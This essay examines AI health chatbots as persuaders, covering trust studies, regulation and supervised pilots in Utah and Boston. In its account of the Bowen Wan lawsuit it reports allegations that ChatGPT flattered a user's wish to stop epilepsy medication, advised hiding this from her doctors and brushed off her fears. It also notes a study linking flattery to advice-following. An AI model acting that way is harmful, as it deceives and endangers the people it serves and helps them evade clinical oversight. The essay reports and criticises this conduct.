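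A defensive doctor knows why she is ordering the scan, and she breaches her duty to put the patient first. A chatbot user may have nobody to ask why the chatbot gave a warning. Switching chatbots may not avoid the slant towards tests either, since all six comparison models favoured them, whereas a patient who doubts one doctor may find another who practises differently. But the chatbot only gives advice, and a doctor still has to order the test. A developer can also correct a slant for all its users at once, which is much easier than changing the habits of thousands of doctors.

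Defensive medicine may explain some of the extra tests in the trial, since a doctor who meets a well-informed and less deferential patient might order a test to guard against a complaint. Chen and colleagues think it more likely that doctors were accommodating patients' requests, because testing rose mainly among doctors who welcomed patients' knowledge. Miao and Wang (2025), in *The Impact of AI on Professional Decision-Making*, registered an experiment for 2026 that may help settle this. Simulated patients bring AI suggestions to doctors, to test whether the doctors adopt them or resist them defensively.

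### Were patients better off?

Chen and colleagues decline to say whether the chatbot did more good than harm. Doctors in China have long overprescribed antibiotics, so some of the reduction was probably beneficial. But the trial did not assess whether patients who left without a prescription needed one, or whether the extra tests found anything. Fewer return visits could mean that patients recovered, went elsewhere or gave up. There was no detectable change in total spending, though the estimate is compatible with a rise or fall of about 7%.

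To judge the effect on welfare, researchers would need to follow patients' health for longer and ask independent doctors to review the prescriptions and test results. They would also need to know what the patients wanted, because someone who dislikes taking tablets could reasonably value the same changes differently from someone who fears a missed cancer.

Warnings that reduce unnecessary antibiotic use could harm a patient who needs a drug and is already afraid of it. The woman with atrial fibrillation who refuses warfarin thinks more about bleeding than about a stroke. A chatbot that warned her about bleeding and suggested another test could strengthen her fear without telling her about her risk of stroke without treatment.

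## How patients respond to advice from AI and from clinicians

A chatbot's warning about bleeding harms the woman who fears warfarin only if it affects what she does. Researchers have measured responses to medical advice in four ways, which often give different results. The woman might say in a survey that she doesn't trust AI (stated trust), judge this answer reliable (a rating), plan to refuse warfarin (an intention), and then take it because her doctor explains the risk of a stroke (an action). A claim that patients "trust" or "distrust" AI is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the four the researchers measured.

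### Stated trust

When researchers ask about AI in general terms, most people prefer doctors. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 43.9% of 13,507 patients trusted AI to provide reliable health information. In a March survey of 2,093 British adults, described in King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), 55% said they would want a second doctor to review the case if an AI approved by the health service disagreed with a doctor's diagnosis, and only 7% said they would follow the AI.

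The preference for doctors depends partly on which doctor people imagine. In the same survey, 58% trusted a doctor more than AI to predict which patients were most at risk of a stroke. The share fell to 45% when the question described a doctor at the end of a long and busy shift.

### What a label does

The best-known experiments on this preference predate today's chatbots. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less likely to use care from an automated provider and would pay less for it. They traced this to people's worry that a machine would overlook what was unusual about their case. They reported that the resistance disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human provider's decision.

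Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed to another result in the same data. In three of the experiments, people chose between a human provider and a second provider, either another human or a computer, on a scale from 1 to 7, where answers above 4 favoured the second provider. When the computer was more accurate than the human, people on average preferred the computer, with average answers ranging from 4.64 to 5.97. Accuracy explained 45% to 48% of the variation in answers that other factors did not account for. Whether the second provider was a human or a computer explained 13% to 22%.

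Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) argued in their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, that people weigh their resistance to AI against other considerations, so high enough accuracy can outweigh it. But someone who asks a chatbot about a rash rarely knows how accurate it is.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed people four short exchanges about colonoscopy, agoraphobia, acid reflux and giving up smoking. The first group was 1,050 people from about 60 countries, and the second was 1,230 people in Britain. ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had corrected them. Everyone read the same text, but the researchers attributed it to a physician, an AI, or an AI working with a physician. They gave participants no information about accuracy.

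In the first experiment, people who thought a physician had written the advice found it more reliable (by 0.28 standard deviations) and more empathetic (by 0.27) than those who thought an AI had, but no easier to understand. In the second experiment, those who thought a physician had written it were also more willing to follow it, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. This difference is modest, since a random person from the physician group would be more willing than a random person from the AI group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

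People rated advice from an AI no higher when a physician was involved than when the AI worked alone. This seems to conflict with the 2019 result, but the roles differed. In the 2019 experiment a human made the decision with an AI's support, whereas here the second group read about a chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised.

Reis and colleagues also offered the British participants a link to the fictitious platform that had supposedly produced the advice. Saving the link was the experiment's closest measure of behavior, and the label made no detectable difference, with 19.3% saving the link to the physicians' platform and 18.5% saving the link to the AI's. Participants were apparently just as curious to try the AI platform, even though they thought less of its advice.

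### When people don't know the source

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues first tested how people respond to unlabeled medical answers. They took patients' questions and doctors' answers from an online health forum and had GPT-3, now a very old model, answer the same questions. Four physicians graded the AI's answers for accuracy.

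When 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, they were right 50% to 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. Another 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them. The scores below run from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Judged valid | Understood | Trustworthy | Would follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
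| Doctor's | 81% | 3.97 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI's, high accuracy | 95% | 4.58 | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI's, low accuracy | 87% | 4.48 | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People trusted the accurate AI answers more than the doctors' answers. They trusted the less accurate AI answers about as much as the doctors', with no statistically significant difference. The differences in willingness to follow the advice were not statistically significant either. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, which introduces a questionnaire for measuring such trust, therefore overstates the result when it cites the study as showing that patients often trust AI over clinicians even when the AI is demonstrably wrong.

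The "low accuracy" category also included answers that most of the physicians graded "maybe", so not all of its answers were wrong, let alone dangerous. The grades may have been harsh. In a further comparison, physicians who knew which answers came from an AI rated them as less accurate than the doctors' answers, while physicians who didn't know found no significant difference. The doctors' answers were brief forum posts, some of them hard to follow, so they are a poor proxy for a consultation. The more secure finding is that readers gave only slightly lower marks to answers that physicians doubted.

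Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 142 people health information written by either a professional or a language model, and labelled some of each as human and some as AI. People trusted the model's text more than the professionals', but they also trusted text labelled as human more than text labelled as AI. A person can therefore like an AI's answer and still trust it less because it is labelled as AI.

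### Following the advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, came closer to measuring whether people act on advice. They had 2,302 people, representative of the British population, talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. The participants knew they were talking to a language model, and the researchers had told them to treat its advice with caution.

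Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, as did 73.0% of those who had discussed their health. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% reported following it. The rate did not depend on how consequential or hard to reverse the advice was.

These figures are self-reported, and 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, which for them might have meant trying a new walking route. Some people may simply say yes to such a question. The 16-point difference is better evidence of influence than the headline figure, though it compares two kinds of chatbot conversation rather than a chatbot with a doctor. The participants were not patients facing a medical decision, and a filter removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them.

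Following the advice did not clearly make people better off. By the follow-up, those who had received personal advice had gained no more in wellbeing than those who had talked about their hobbies. This matters for any defence of chatbots persuading users for their own good, because such persuasion is meant to benefit users as well as get them to act.

The British survey asked about a more worrying action, staying away from a doctor. King's College London reports that 15% of adults had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a family doctor or another part of the health service. Of the 866 people who had used AI for health, 21% had at some point decided against seeking professional advice because of something a chatbot said, but 76% said a chatbot had encouraged them to seek it.

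Some of those who stayed at home will have had a cold and were right to stay there, and the survey cannot show how many needed care. People may also use a chatbot instead of a doctor without trusting it more. A quarter of users said long waits for the health service were one of their main reasons. PBS reports that in Gallup's American survey, about four in ten wanted help outside normal hours and about three in ten did not want to pay for a visit.

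People who can consult both an AI and a doctor seem to give the doctor the final say. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, disagreements were uncommon and rarely led people to side with the AI. When disagreements did occur, most people asked for clarification or saw another physician. But patients don't simply defer to doctors. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients for four weeks and found that they used language models to negotiate decisions with their clinicians. The Sichuan patients who were offered a chatbot were also somewhat less likely to say they would follow the doctor's advice fully.

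### A right answer that never reaches the user

Advice can also fail before anyone decides whether to trust it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

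| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. On their own, the models identified conditions almost perfectly, but most of that information was lost in conversation. They were much less accurate about what to do, so many people would have ended up with the wrong plan even if the conversations had conveyed the models' advice perfectly.

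The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect answers. For example, a man with gallstones might type that his stomach hurts without mentioning that the pain is on his right side and comes after fatty meals. He doesn't know that these details matter, but a doctor would ask about them.

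*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this distance between a vague complaint and a well-described case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, a doctor's diagnosis from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

A good answer may also be hard to use. In an example from *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models advise people on what care they need, a dizzy user receives plenty of relevant information, but the question about her symptoms that she needs to answer first comes at the very end of the reply.

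The three models in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but there are still reasons for caution. *CARE-Bench* cites an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Qazinform's *Before asking AI about your symptoms, read this guide* reports a test of four chatbots on 222 patients' questions, in which 5% to 13% of the answers contained unsafe advice. Both experiments used written cases or questions, so neither shows how people would fare with current models. Simulated patients can't show this either, because Bean and colleagues found that they did not predict the failures of real users, which is also a reason to be careful with the simulated emergency patients and smokers in earlier experiments.

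### Why distrust and reliance coexist

People who say they prefer doctors and then act on a chatbot's advice aren't necessarily being inconsistent. In surveys they usually compare an AI with a doctor, but when they need advice in the middle of the night, an AI is often the only option.

People are also responding to different things in the two cases. A label makes them think about AI in general, including whatever they have heard about its mistakes, while an answer gives them a clear paragraph about their own problem. In the *NEJM AI* study, people found the AI's paragraphs easier to understand than the doctors'. The label's effect is also small compared with the general tendency to take advice, since most willing people remain willing after a drop of 0.3 standard deviations in willingness.

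This account fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly. To test it, researchers would need to measure all four responses in the same patients, ideally using medical records to show what the patients did.

### Reasons the patient can assess

Persuasion requires a patient to weigh medical reasons, judging whether each is true and how much it matters to her. She is the best judge of how much a reason matters, but it is much harder for her to tell whether it is true, as the similar ratings for more and less accurate answers suggest.

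People do respond to the quality of reasons in some settings. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted an AI's moral advice less often when it came with a bad justification. But most adults can spot a bad moral argument without special training, and medical arguments can be harder to judge. For example, "Warfarin can cause serious bleeding, so you are safer without it" looks like a good reason to avoid the drug to anyone who doesn't know how much it reduces the risk of a stroke.

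Patients cannot easily check medical claims from either a doctor or a chatbot. But a doctor has usually asked questions and examined the patient first, so her reasons are more likely to fit the case. If a man with gallstones doesn't mention the pain on his right side, a chatbot can give him a reason to take an antacid that is sound given what he described, and he can still make the wrong choice after weighing it carefully.

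Some of a chatbot's influence may not depend on reasons. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow the advice when the model flattered them more. This is only a correlation, and overall sycophancy showed no such link. When the researchers varied personalisation at random, giving the model people's personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The experiment doesn't show whether the details made the advice more relevant, which would be acceptable, or only more appealing, which would be less so.

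The guide that Qazinform describes advises users to ask a chatbot for links to reliable sources, open them, and tell their doctor that they used a chatbot. The advice is sensible, but a frightened person is unlikely to follow all of it. Developers can leave less to the user by having the assistant ask about symptoms the user hasn't mentioned before it advises, state the risks of both options, and say what further information would change its answer. The woman with atrial fibrillation still couldn't verify the bleeding and stroke figures herself, but she would have both to take to her doctor.

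### Telling users that the adviser is an AI

Readers can't reliably recognise an AI's answer, so someone has to tell them. Sun and colleagues note that regulations such as the EU's AI Act increasingly require labels. The experiments also support labelling on ethical grounds, because if people are less willing to follow advice when they learn that it came from an AI, the source matters to them. *Montgomery* concerned the risks of treatment, but its reasoning also applies to the identity of an adviser. A hospital that hid an AI's role because patients might otherwise ignore the advice would be withholding information for the same reason that McLellan didn't mention shoulder dystocia.

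Being honest about AI involvement may discourage patients from following good advice. The advice in the 2024 experiments was sound, but the AI label made people less willing to follow it. Reis and colleagues call this a bias and want to counteract it. But their participants didn't know how accurate the AI was, and it is reasonable for people to prefer a trained physician when they know nothing else.

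Pezzo and Beckstead's analysis suggests that telling people how well the AI performs would be a better remedy than hiding the source. The developer would have to choose the right figure. When Bean and colleagues tested models without users, the models identified the condition in 95% of cases, but people who used those models succeeded in about a third of cases at best. Giving users the 95% figure would badly mislead them.

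An AI label also does little to protect people from bad advice. Luettgau's participants knew they were talking to a language model and had been told to be cautious, but three-quarters still said they followed its advice. The label is the same on a chatbot's best and worst answers, so it can't help users tell them apart. The developer remains responsible for the quality of the advice, even when it is clearly labeled as AI.

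The hardest cases are when a doctor and an AI share the work. Shekar and colleagues mention that several American hospital systems have begun using language models to answer patients' messages. A patient who receives such a reply from her doctor's account will probably assume that the doctor wrote it, and may read care and attention into sentences the doctor only skimmed. A note saying that an AI drafted the message and the doctor checked it would correct this, but it might also make the patient trust the message less, as it did in the 2024 experiments. The doctor could reassure the patient by adding what the check involved, for example comparing the suggested dose with the patient's latest blood test.

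## Accountability of clinicians and of AI health assistants

A doctor who checks an AI's draft before sending it takes responsibility for the advice, but nobody has that role when a patient consults a chatbot alone. On 27 October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI over conversations in which they say ChatGPT coached her to stop taking her epilepsy medication. A doctor who gave the same advice would answer to a court, a licensing board and colleagues.

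### The death of Bowen Wan

Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication* relays *New York Times* reporting based on a review of Wan's chat logs. According to that reporting, she feared that her anti-seizure drug, lamotrigine, was slowing her speech while she looked for a new job. In January 2026 she asked about cutting her daily dose from 400 to 300 milligrams. The chatbot called this reasonable and achievable, then wrote schedules for lowering the dose further. She raised worries about the reduction at least 158 times. After one frightening episode, the chatbot replied, "You have absolutely no need to worry." It sometimes told her to talk to a medical professional, but often it did not.

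According to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, the parents also allege in their complaint that ChatGPT planned a reduction to zero over about 25 days, advised her to hide it before a medical appointment, and encouraged her to continue after she reported a seizure on 9 February. She died around 12 February. The complaint says the county medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy and found little lamotrigine in her body.

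No court has ruled on these allegations, and the medical examiner's finding does not establish that ChatGPT caused her death. About 1 in 1,000 adults with epilepsy die this way each year, including some who take their medication, though uncontrolled seizures raise the risk. Wan had used GPT-4o, and OpenAI said that newer models are better at spotting urgent situations. The company also called the case heartbreaking and said that ChatGPT should not replace medical care.

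If the logs are as reported, the chatbot agreed with Wan's wish for a lower dose and also argued against her repeated doubts about the plan. When she described confusion, it told her that her brain was returning to its own rhythm. Confusion and missing time can be signs of a seizure in someone coming off an anti-seizure drug.

### If a doctor had given the advice

Suppose Wan's family doctor had told her to stop lamotrigine and had explained away her confusion in the same words. Her parents could sue for malpractice, and would have to show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the accepted standard and so caused her death. A doctor owes that duty to every patient. On the standard of care, Wan's neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, told the *New York Times* that he would be committing malpractice if he took her off a drug that was clearly working. Causation would be harder to prove,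 as it will be against OpenAI.

The doctor would also answer to Washington State's medical commission, which can restrict, suspend or revoke her licence. State law treats negligence that creates an unreasonable risk of harm as unprofessional conduct, so the commission would not need to prove that she caused a death. This partly fills the gap Robinson saw in negligence law, which does not cover patients who escape harm. If the doctor's insurer paid the parents, it would have to report the payment to a federal data bank that hospitals must check before letting a doctor practise.

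Fiduciary duty matters most when doctors stand to gain from their advice. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's Supreme Court held that doctors seeking consent must disclose research or financial interests that might affect their judgement. American law also requires drug and device companies to disclose, in a public database, their payments to doctors, and bans kickbacks for prescribing drugs that federal programmes pay for. These rules leave many conflicts in place, since a surgeon paid per operation still earns more by operating.

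Colleagues might have stopped the plan before it did harm. A doctor who withdraws a drug normally records the change, so Poolos could have seen it and objected. A pharmacist might also have asked why the refills had stopped. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT helped Wan avoid this kind of check by praising her refusal of a blood test.

### What clinical oversight misses

Even negligent care often goes unpunished. Russell Localio and colleagues estimated in a 1991 study of New York hospitals that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. In a 2010 survey by Catherine DesRoches and colleagues, 17% of American doctors had direct knowledge of an impaired or incompetent colleague where they worked, and about a third of them had not reported that colleague.

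Persuasion is harder to police than a bad prescription because tone, emphasis and the order of options are rarely recorded. A clinician could write "risks discussed, patient agrees" about both the man with the kidney stone and a patient who had made up his own mind. McLellan's reason for not mentioning shoulder dystocia became known because she gave evidence in court. When researchers record consultations, they find many that fall short. For a 1999 study, Clarence Braddock and colleagues taped more than 1,000 visits to American surgeons and primary care doctors, and judged that only 9% of the decisions met their criteria for being fully informed.

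A defender of AI assistants could therefore say that critics hold chatbots to a standard that nobody enforces on doctors, and for framing and tone this is largely true. A medical board is very unlikely to suspend a doctor for quoting a relative risk reduction for mammography. But the possibility of a complaint can restrain doctors who never receive one, and a doctor has usually spent years working under seniors who could correct how she talked to patients. She could also lose her career for telling a patient to stop an epilepsy drug and hide that he has stopped.

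### Who answers for a chatbot

A model has no licence and cannot pay damages, so any accountability must fall on the company that built it or the organisation that offers it to patients. Wan's parents are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and accuse the company of practising medicine without a licence. Their case is one of several product liability claims over GPT-4o. Such claims usually depend on whether a product had a defective design or inadequate warnings, so they do not require a doctor–patient relationship.

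The parents' lawyers rely partly on OpenAI's rules for its models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that users cannot override the *Model Spec*'s rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but that its guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have made prescription advice equally off-limits. The copyright rule is good evidence that the company knew how to write a firm rule. But a ban on all prescription advice would go too far, because it would prevent an assistant from warning someone not to stop taking lamotrigine. A rule against writing a withdrawal schedule without the prescriber's involvement would be narrower.

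OpenAI might also try to rely on Section 230, an American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Semafor's *A new lawsuit against OpenAI could challenge rule protecting online content* (2025) notes that this would be difficult because a chatbot's words come from the company's servers, not from another user. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework. States can also sue. According to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026), Reuters reported that eight states had filed suits alleging that ChatGPT harmed users.

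But courts act after the harm, and no licensing board could have suspended GPT-4o while Wan was using it. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, a day after her estimated death, but it had announced the removal two weeks earlier.

A chatbot is much easier to investigate than a doctor. Reporters could count Wan's worries because her messages survived, whereas a doctor's notes might have reduced weeks of conversation to a few lines. But logs help a patient only if someone acts on them in time. The company normally holds them, and outsiders see them when a user, a family or a court hands them over. Having staff read every conversation would seriously intrude on users' privacy, since people tell chatbots things they would hide from a stranger. A developer could instead have software look for a dangerous pattern, such as repeated fear about a falling dose of an anti-seizure drug,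 and alert a clinician. Users would need to know this beforehand, just as a psychiatric patient should know what an assistant reports to his team.

### What the current rules cover

Few of the existing rules deal directly with persuasion. The table applies four of them to a chatbot that advises a user to stop taking an epilepsy drug.

| Rule | Status | Would it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 489 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Only if the chatbot implied that a licensed human was advising |
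| Illinois's AI therapy law | In force since August 2025 | Probably not, because this is not mental health care |
| US medical device law | In force | Perhaps, depending on the product's intended use |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Applies since 2 February 2025 | Perhaps, if the system used manipulative or deceptive techniques |

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) bars AI systems and their advertising from using terms that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice. It covers both developers and deployers, and counts each use of a banned term as a separate violation. The licensing board for the relevant profession can ask a court for an injunction. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) records the board's support for the bill and its plan for an enforcement code. The law gives medical regulators some power over AI companies, but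 only over false credentials, so a chatbot that introduces itself as an AI and then argues for a dangerous plan does not violate it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* is stricter but narrower. It bars companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Professionals may use AI for tasks such as keeping records, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation.

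The Illinois law defines therapy to include services that improve "behavioral health", so it could apply to some of the counselling chatbots described earlier, perhaps including one that uses motivational interviewing with smokers. Self-help materials are exempt if they do not purport to offer therapy. The law may therefore have the perverse effect of barring a clinic from letting a closely supervised chatbot counsel its clients, while allowing a company to offer the public an unsupervised one described as self-help.

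The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress exempted software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating a disease. A chatbot that urges people to walk more therefore counts as a wellness product, but one meant to adjust lamotrigine doses does not. The FDA revised its guidance on wellness products in January 2026. Congress also exempted some software that supports treatment decisions, but only when health professionals use it.

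Intended use depends heavily on what a company claims, so a general chatbot can routinely discuss treatment while its maker says treatment is not its purpose. The FDA also seems reluctant to intervene. The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека* cites an Associated Press report that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot and planned a restrained approach.

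Only the EU's AI Act addresses manipulation itself. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the techniques cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that quoted only survival figures would be manipulating the user by the definition used here, but the ban probably wouldn't cover it.

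Recital 29 of the Act says the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy or physical rehabilitation, that follows the applicable law and medical standards, for example on the patient's explicit consent. European lawmakers thus accepted part of the argument from precedent, but limited the exception to medical treatment that meets these standards. A hospital that uses an AI in rehabilitation might rely on the exception, but a company whose general chatbot presses people at home to change their medication would have a much weaker claim to it.

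### Three ways to supervise an assistant

In practice, the user's protection depends largely on the arrangement around the model.

| | ChatGPT Health | Doctronic in Utah | Google's AMIE in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answers health questions, using the user's records if she connects them | Renews existing prescriptions | Takes a history and suggests possible diagnoses before a visit |
| Human check | None before the user reads the answer | A doctor approves each renewal in the first phase | Clinicians monitored conversations and could intervene |
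| Who can stop it | OpenAI | The company or the state | The clinicians and researchers |

OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is meant to support medical care, not replace it, and that it does not use these conversations to train its main models. In its general terms of use in 2025, OpenAI told users not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the past year. A court might not enforce that cap after a death. The terms also conflict with any plan to persuade users, because a company cannot consistently persuade someone to change her treatment while telling her not to rely on what it says.

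Utah regulators agreed to suspend some of their rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and the approved list does not include lamotrigine. A doctor must approve renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy and review those for the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, doctors check a monthly sample of 5–10%.

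The agreement includes some of the protections that a consumer chatbot lacks. Doctronic must log every decision point, report monthly to the state, and tell users how to complain. It may not sell users' data or use it for advertising, even in anonymous form. Patients and pharmacists can send any renewal to a doctor. Anyone harmed may still sue the company. But the state's licensing division promises not to take action over authorised renewals, even against a doctor who is only the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the Stanford scholar Michelle Mello found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for errors that injure patients.

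The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), on the grounds that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The board only advises the department, so it could not force a suspension. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor.

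After five months, Doctronic's AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious. But the doctors judged each case on information the AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it failed to ask about a symptom. The Utah Department of Commerce set a stricter test for a second company, Legion, whose system needs more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement lists the rate at which doctors concur as a benchmark but sets no minimum.

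About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. The state has since expanded the approach, and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more agreements, including one that allows an AI to prescribe for acne. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that a new prescription-renewal pilot has clearer liability provisions and independent evaluation, which suggests the state took some of the criticism seriously.

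AMIE had the closest supervision. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* summarises a *Lancet* report on 98 patients who talked to AMIE in 2025 before urgent appointments at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Clinicians monitored the conversations and never had to stop one for safety, though they clarified clinical points in five cases and found one hallucination. With a sample this small, the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as about 3%.

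In 44 cases the patient's own doctor read the transcript before the visit. One doctor noticed that a patient seemed more anxious after AMIE had mentioned lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possibility. A supervisor looking only for medical errors might have missed this, since the suggestion could have been medically sound. The patient's doctor was about to see him and could put the possibility in perspective. But this supervision requires a clinician to review every conversation, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that AI will save clinicians time.

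None of these arrangements tests persuasion directly. Doctronic renews prescriptions a doctor has already chosen, and AMIE prepares patients to see a doctor who will advise them. There is less reason for these two supervised systems to change anyone's mind than for the consumer product, which takes questions about almost any decision.

### Does the licence to persuade depend on a relationship?

Some legal scholars think a doctor's authority comes from her relationship with the patient. Claudia Haupt's *Artificial Professional Advice* (2019) examines how far the law of professional advice can apply to AI. That law addresses the fact that clients know much less than their advisers and have to trust them. Fiduciary duties, licensing and malpractice liability help to justify that trust. On this view, a doctor may press her advice on a patient because the law requires her to act in his interests,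 and a company that merely sells access to a chatbot has not earned the same permission.

The law could impose such duties on companies. Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that online businesses that collect personal information should be "information fiduciaries", with duties of care and loyalty towards their users. Lina Khan and David Pozen answered in 2019 that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. A chatbot company that earns more when people keep talking has this conflict. Doctors have financial conflicts as well, but a doctor who recommends needless surgery cannot defend it by citing a duty to investors.

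A duty of loyalty also covers situations that nobody anticipated. Utah's contract can ban the sale of data because its drafters thought of that, but they could not list every way an assistant's wording might favour the company. A fiduciary has to ask whose interest the wording serves, even when no rule mentions it. But doctors who overstate drug reactions to avoid an argument show that a duty gives patients little protection if nobody checks it. Both loyalty and inspection are necessary, and an AI company is currently more likely to have promised loyalty than to have submitted to inspection.

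### Computer knows best

A company could be entirely loyal to its users and still impose its idea of a good life on them. Rosalind McDougall's *Computer knows best?* (2019) raised this worry about IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments for doctors. She argued that a ranking based on length of life could override the priorities of a patient who cared more about something else, and so bring back paternalism with a computer in the doctor's place. She wanted designers to build systems that could take different patients' values into account.

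Ezio Di Nucci replied the same year that McDougall had overlooked how machine learning might personalise care, and had blurred the difference between giving advice and making a decision. A ranking does not stop the patient choosing the second treatment on the list. He is right about that, but advice can still steer people who cannot check it, which is why so much of medical ethics concerns what doctors say. The models Basu tested adjusted their recommendations only slightly to patients' values, too little to answer McDougall.

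In the Wan case, as alleged, the chatbot endorsed the user's wish to cut her dose and overrode her caution. This is almost the opposite of paternalism, since a paternalistic adviser would have overridden the wish. Safeguards against one error can worsen the other, because a developer who trains a model to stop lecturing users may also make it too ready to go along with them. An assistant must be able to refuse to help with a dangerous plan without trying to run the person's life. Doctors do this routinely when they tell a patient that the choice is hers but that they will not write the prescription.

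### Could tested competence be enough?

Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and others think AI could earn a role in medicine by passing tests like those for doctors. Bressman says Utah has in effect given a medical licence to a nonhuman, and that such systems should have to meet standards as rigorous as those doctors meet through years of exams and supervised training. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

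This approach appeals to people who judge advice by its results. If an assistant gives better advice than most doctors and harms fewer people, a patient may not care whether it owes her loyalty. Regulators could also tighten or loosen supervision in response to evidence, as in Utah's phases, whereas a doctor's licence usually lasts for decades unless something goes wrong.

But a licence for a persuader would need a different examination. Bean and colleagues' trial showed that a test without real users can badly overstate how much a system helps people. An examiner would also have to check whether patients understood the options, whether the advice followed their goals and what happened when they pushed back. Wan's conversations went on for weeks, so a test of single questions could miss the failure her parents allege. The licence would also have to lapse when the company changed the model.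 Mello warns of "scope creep", in which vendors make significant changes after approval without the scrutiny the original system received.

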